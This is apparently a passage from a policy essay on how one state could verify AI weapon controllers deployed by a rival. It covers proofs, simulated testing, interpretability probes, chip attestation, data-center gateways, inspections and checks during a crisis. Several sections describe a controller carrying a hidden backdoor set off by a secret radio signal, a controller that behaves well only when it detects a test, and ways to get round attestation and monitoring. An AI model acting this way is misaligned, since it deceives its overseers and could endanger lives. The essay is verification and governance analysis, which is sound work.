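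*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right property and the right assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the geofence illustrates their point. The proof would assume that the position reading is correct, that the real processor matches its description, and that no second wire leads to the missile release. Orland would have to inspect the wiring to check the last assumption.

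This method does not work for the network's own decisions. "Beyond the line" is a comparison between numbers, but "only in response to an attack" would require a mathematical definition of which radar pictures show an attack. If engineers had such a definition, they would have little need for a neural network to recognize attacks. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small networks, such as that slight changes to a particular input will not change the output, but that is far from proving that a network will hold fire in a crisis.

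If Suvia trained the constraint into the network, inspectors could at least check the training. Suvia would save copies of the network at intervals, along with the training data and code. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals on computers they trust, and check whether the results roughly matched the saved copies. Baker and colleagues warn that a government might forge records of training it never did, and that catching this requires further tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proof of training among the methods that still need research and development.

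A drone controller might be small enough for inspectors to repeat all of its training. They would then know what Suvia had tried to teach it, but they would still have to find out what the controller had learned.

### Will it behave accordingly?

The most practical method is to test the system in simulated crises. Orland and Suvia would describe the situations that worry them, generate many variations, run the controller in each, and count how often it attacks without cause.

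Orland needs surprisingly few tests. In the geofence example, it could tolerate a 14 percent chance of an accidental attack. If the true chance were 14 percent or higher, the controller would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing tests on 20 randomly chosen crises without a failure. To show that the chance was below one in a thousand, Orland would need only about 3,000 tests, all successful.

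But this calculation is valid only if the simulated crises are a fair sample of real ones, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample. If the simulator leaves out a kind of radar interference that occurs in a real crisis, even thousands of successful tests don't show how the system would handle it.

Tests are also better at finding accidental faults than deception. Suvia could train the controller to hold its fire until it received a secret radio signal, and a million tests without the signal would not expose this. A controller might also behave well only when it detected a test from some cue in the simulation, such as an unusually clean radar picture. Inspectors could search for inputs that make the controller fail and include recordings from real patrols in their tests, but they could not try every input.

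Interpretability methods can provide evidence from inside the network. For example, inspectors could record the network's internal activity while it processes scenes of attacks and of harmless flights, then train a simple program called a probe to tell the two apart from this activity. They could then check whether the attack pattern also appears when the controller processes a tanker flight. Developers have started to use probes in some commercial products, but more ambitious methods are still experimental. A probe that worked on ordinary scenes might fail to detect a pattern that Suvia had disguised.

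*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, indicates that visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what a model will do, even though a model that explains itself in words may seem easier to check.

Testing and interpretability are therefore the least dependable of the methods Orland would need, and nobody knows whether their error rate is below the one-in-three limit from the earlier game. Suvia can reduce the problem by relying on the lock wherever possible. If the lock works, Orland needs to know only how the network behaves within the permitted limits.

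### Is the deployed system the one inspectors saw?

Suvia could show inspectors a perfect controller and deploy a different one. To detect this, the inspectors would calculate a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a short string of characters that identifies it. Changing even one number in the network would change the hash, and finding another program with the same hash would be practically impossible.

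A fingerprint helps only if it comes from the software that is actually running. Remote attestation is meant to ensure this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, where nobody should be able to read it.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to run. The chip then takes the fingerprint of the program it loads.
3. Orland sends a new random number, so that Suvia cannot reuse an old answer.
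4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its key.
5. Orland checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one its inspectors recorded.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the signed report used in attestation identifies both the software and the machine running it, without requiring trust in the machine's other software. Intel, AMD and Arm already offer versions of the technology. This makes attestation the most mature method for the third claim, although it does not show whether the approved program behaves well.

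Attestation is less convincing when the government being checked owns the chips and may have made them. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device in 2020, despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. If the chips came from a Suvian factory, Suvia could also keep a copy of every secret key and sign whatever it liked.

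Orland could guard against this by picking some chips at random and taking them apart layer by layer to compare them with the published design. Baker and colleagues consider such methods ambitious. A flaw in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired, so flawed chips would usually have to be replaced. By their figures, replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But Suvia has only 200 drones, so it could afford to fit each one with a simple security chip that both countries had examined.

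Suvia could also keep an approved controller elsewhere to answer Orland's questions while a different one flew the drone. The security chip would therefore have to be physically attached to the missile release, under a seal that shows tampering. Inspectors would check a random sample of the seals.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, take a related approach for AI chips in data centers. Early proposals put the chips in tamper-proof enclosures that would block forbidden work. Later ones focus more on separate devices that intercept the data moving between chips and compare it with what the owner has declared. Engineers can design a separate device for security instead of speed. They can add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,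 the claims that FlexHEGs are meant to support still need research and development, as do the more demanding forms of attestation.

### Is there an unconstrained system elsewhere?

The fourth claim is the hardest to verify because it concerns everything that Suvia has not shown. But a large AI system leaves physical traces, because it needs thousands of specialized chips, a building, a great deal of electricity and staff. Inspectors could look for an undeclared system in known data centers and elsewhere.

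In a known data center, power meters could show that the chips were using more electricity than the declared work required. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a more precise method, which builds on the "digital perimeters" that Ben Harack and colleagues described in 2025. A gateway would sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world:

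1. The gateway rewrites the technical details of each message, such as its timing, where an operator could hide information. It uses random numbers that neither side controls.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the content and sends only that to the inspectors.
3. The operator receives a copy of the same signal through a passive optical splitter, and can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
4. The operator keeps the original content.
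5. Later, the inspectors choose fingerprints at random. The operator must supply the matching content to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with. This matters because, according to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single way of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

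If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would catch it 96 percent of the time. But a single order to attack might be one message in a billion, and the same number of checks would have only about a 1 in 300,000 chance of selecting it. The gateway is much better suited to detecting continuous secret work than a single command.

The gateway also would not stop an operator from running a forbidden system and carrying the results out of the building, so inspectors would have to monitor the site as well. The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively inexpensive parts.

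To find hidden data centers, inspectors could follow a random sample of AI chips from the factory to their destruction and investigate any that went missing. They would also have to find the chips that already exist. Satellites can help locate large buildings, but a government could put its computers underground, underwater or inside an ordinary factory.

Orland should also look beyond Suvia's armed forces. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. An adversary may therefore want assurances about companies that the government barely controls.

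People are another source of evidence. Employees could report violations to inspectors, contradict each other in interviews or pass information to a foreign intelligence service. These methods have long histories and need little new technology. Their reliability depends on how many people know the secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew about a forbidden project had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, a project with 300 people would have a 95 percent chance of exposure, while one with 20 people would have an 18 percent chance. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, even large projects may need fewer people.

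Suvia's batteries and drones pose a more basic problem because their software may run on one ordinary processor, and no one could search Suvia for every computer that could run a drone controller. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they note that small systems may be enough for specialized military work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyzes chip tracking and inspections but leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

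Orland could count weapons instead of programs. A missile launcher is much larger than a chip, and an unconstrained controller can't fire a missile unless someone connects it to a launcher. If Orland knew that Suvia had exactly 20 launchers within range, each with a sealed lock, the number of other programs Suvia had would matter much less. This works less well for small drones, which Suvia could hide in a warehouse, and not at all for cyberattacks, which need no launcher.

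### What an inspection gives away

The evidence that would reassure Orland could also help it attack. Orland could use a list of launchers to choose targets, and access to the controller to learn how to evade it. A tour of a data center could also expose trade secrets. Honest governments therefore have good reasons to refuse inspections, so a refusal is only weak evidence of bad intentions.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is a tradeoff in monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states will arm even though each would prefer an agreement. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999, weeks after American and British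 aircraft bombed the country, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

The tradeoff is not always so severe. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Both had other weapons likely to survive an attack on those bases, including missiles on submarines. Suvia would risk more by disclosing the positions of mobile batteries that depend on staying hidden.

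For software, inspectors might learn only whether a system passed. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, could make this possible:

1. Suvia encrypts its controller, and Orland encrypts its tests.
2. Both governments examine the program that will run the tests.
3. The chip decrypts the controller and the tests only for that program, and neither government can look inside while it runs.
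4. The program produces a signed "pass" or "fail" and nothing else.

Orland would not see the network, and Suvia could not prepare for specific questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The partners in that pilot were willing to cooperate, but Orland and Suvia would each worry that the other had found a way into the chip. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative, a small computing center that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, and the inspected state would control what left the building.

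Even one-word answers can reveal secrets if Orland asks for enough of them. Suppose it wants to know the lowest altitude at which the Suvian batteries can detect an aircraft, and there are 128 possibilities. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining altitudes, so seven answers are enough to find the right one. Suvia would therefore want to limit the number of tests, or allow only one answer for the whole set.

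A single answer would protect Suvia better but give Orland less information. If the controller failed one test in a thousand, Orland would not know whether the controller had made a harmless mistake or fired on an airliner, and Suvia would not know whether its software was faulty or Orland had included an impossible test to make it look dangerous. Showing Suvia the tests would settle that dispute, but Suvia could then train the controller to pass them.

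Baker and colleagues suggest some compromises. Inspectors could receive a small, fixed amount of information beyond "pass" or "fail". Human inspectors who needed to see more could agree to work in isolation, an idea they take from Harack and colleagues. AI inspectors could investigate freely and then have their memories erased, though these inspectors might not be reliable enough. A neutral country could hold the secret tests, but it would need time to prepare and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

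### What Orland could check during a crisis

The engineering literature mostly concerns agreements that last for years, but Orland has six hours. The table gives estimates of what Orland could do in that time, what it could do in several days, and what it could do only before the crisis.

| Claim | In six hours | In several days | Only beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected system has the constraint | Check an existing proof again | Read a short lock program and examine the wiring of a few drones | Agree on the rule, build the lock and write the proof |
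| It will behave accordingly | Run agreed tests with tonight's weather and radar conditions | Search for unusual failures | Build the simulator and compare its results with real patrols |
| It is the one deployed | Request new fingerprints from devices already in place | Inspect a sample of seals | Examine the chips, record the approved fingerprint and attach the seals |
| No unconstrained system exists | Review satellite pictures and reports from existing sources | Visit a few suspicious sites | Count launchers, track chips and recruit sources |

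Checking a fingerprint is the fastest useful step. With the right devices in place, Orland could check every drone's fingerprint within minutes and repeat the check each hour. This would reveal a change Suvia made after the alert began, when an earlier inspection is most likely to be out of date.

On-site inspections are much slower. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each country had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its inspectors arrived. Inspectors already stationed in Suvia could act sooner, but Suvia might not want Orlandish officers near its batteries when it expected an attack. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programs could start at relatively short notice, but an employee is unlikely to contact a hostile government for the first time on the night of a crisis.

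Orland would find the claim that there are no hidden weapons the hardest to check in time. It would have to rely on its years of counting launchers and watching factories. If it started the crisis 60 percent confident that no such weapons existed, six more hours of satellite pictures would probably not change its mind.

A quick check could also make the crisis worse. Suppose Orland thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Suvia is planning an attack. If Suvia is planning one, there is a 60 percent chance that it has altered its drones' software. If it isn't, there is still a 20 percent chance that it has altered the software to fix an urgent security flaw. If the fingerprints don't match, Orland's estimate of an attack rises to 56 percent, and it strikes. A Suvia with no plan to attack would therefore have a 20 percent chance of provoking a war by agreeing to the check.

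The two governments could reduce this danger by registering approved updates in advance and banning all others during an alert. If an honest Suvia then had unexpected software only 2 percent of the time, its risk would fall to one in 50. They could also agree on how to respond to a mismatch. Baker and colleagues list requests for clarification, closer inspection and temporary shutdowns among the possible responses to unclear evidence. An agreement to ground the affected drones for an hour while Suvia explained the change would be easier to reach before anyone had missiles on alert.
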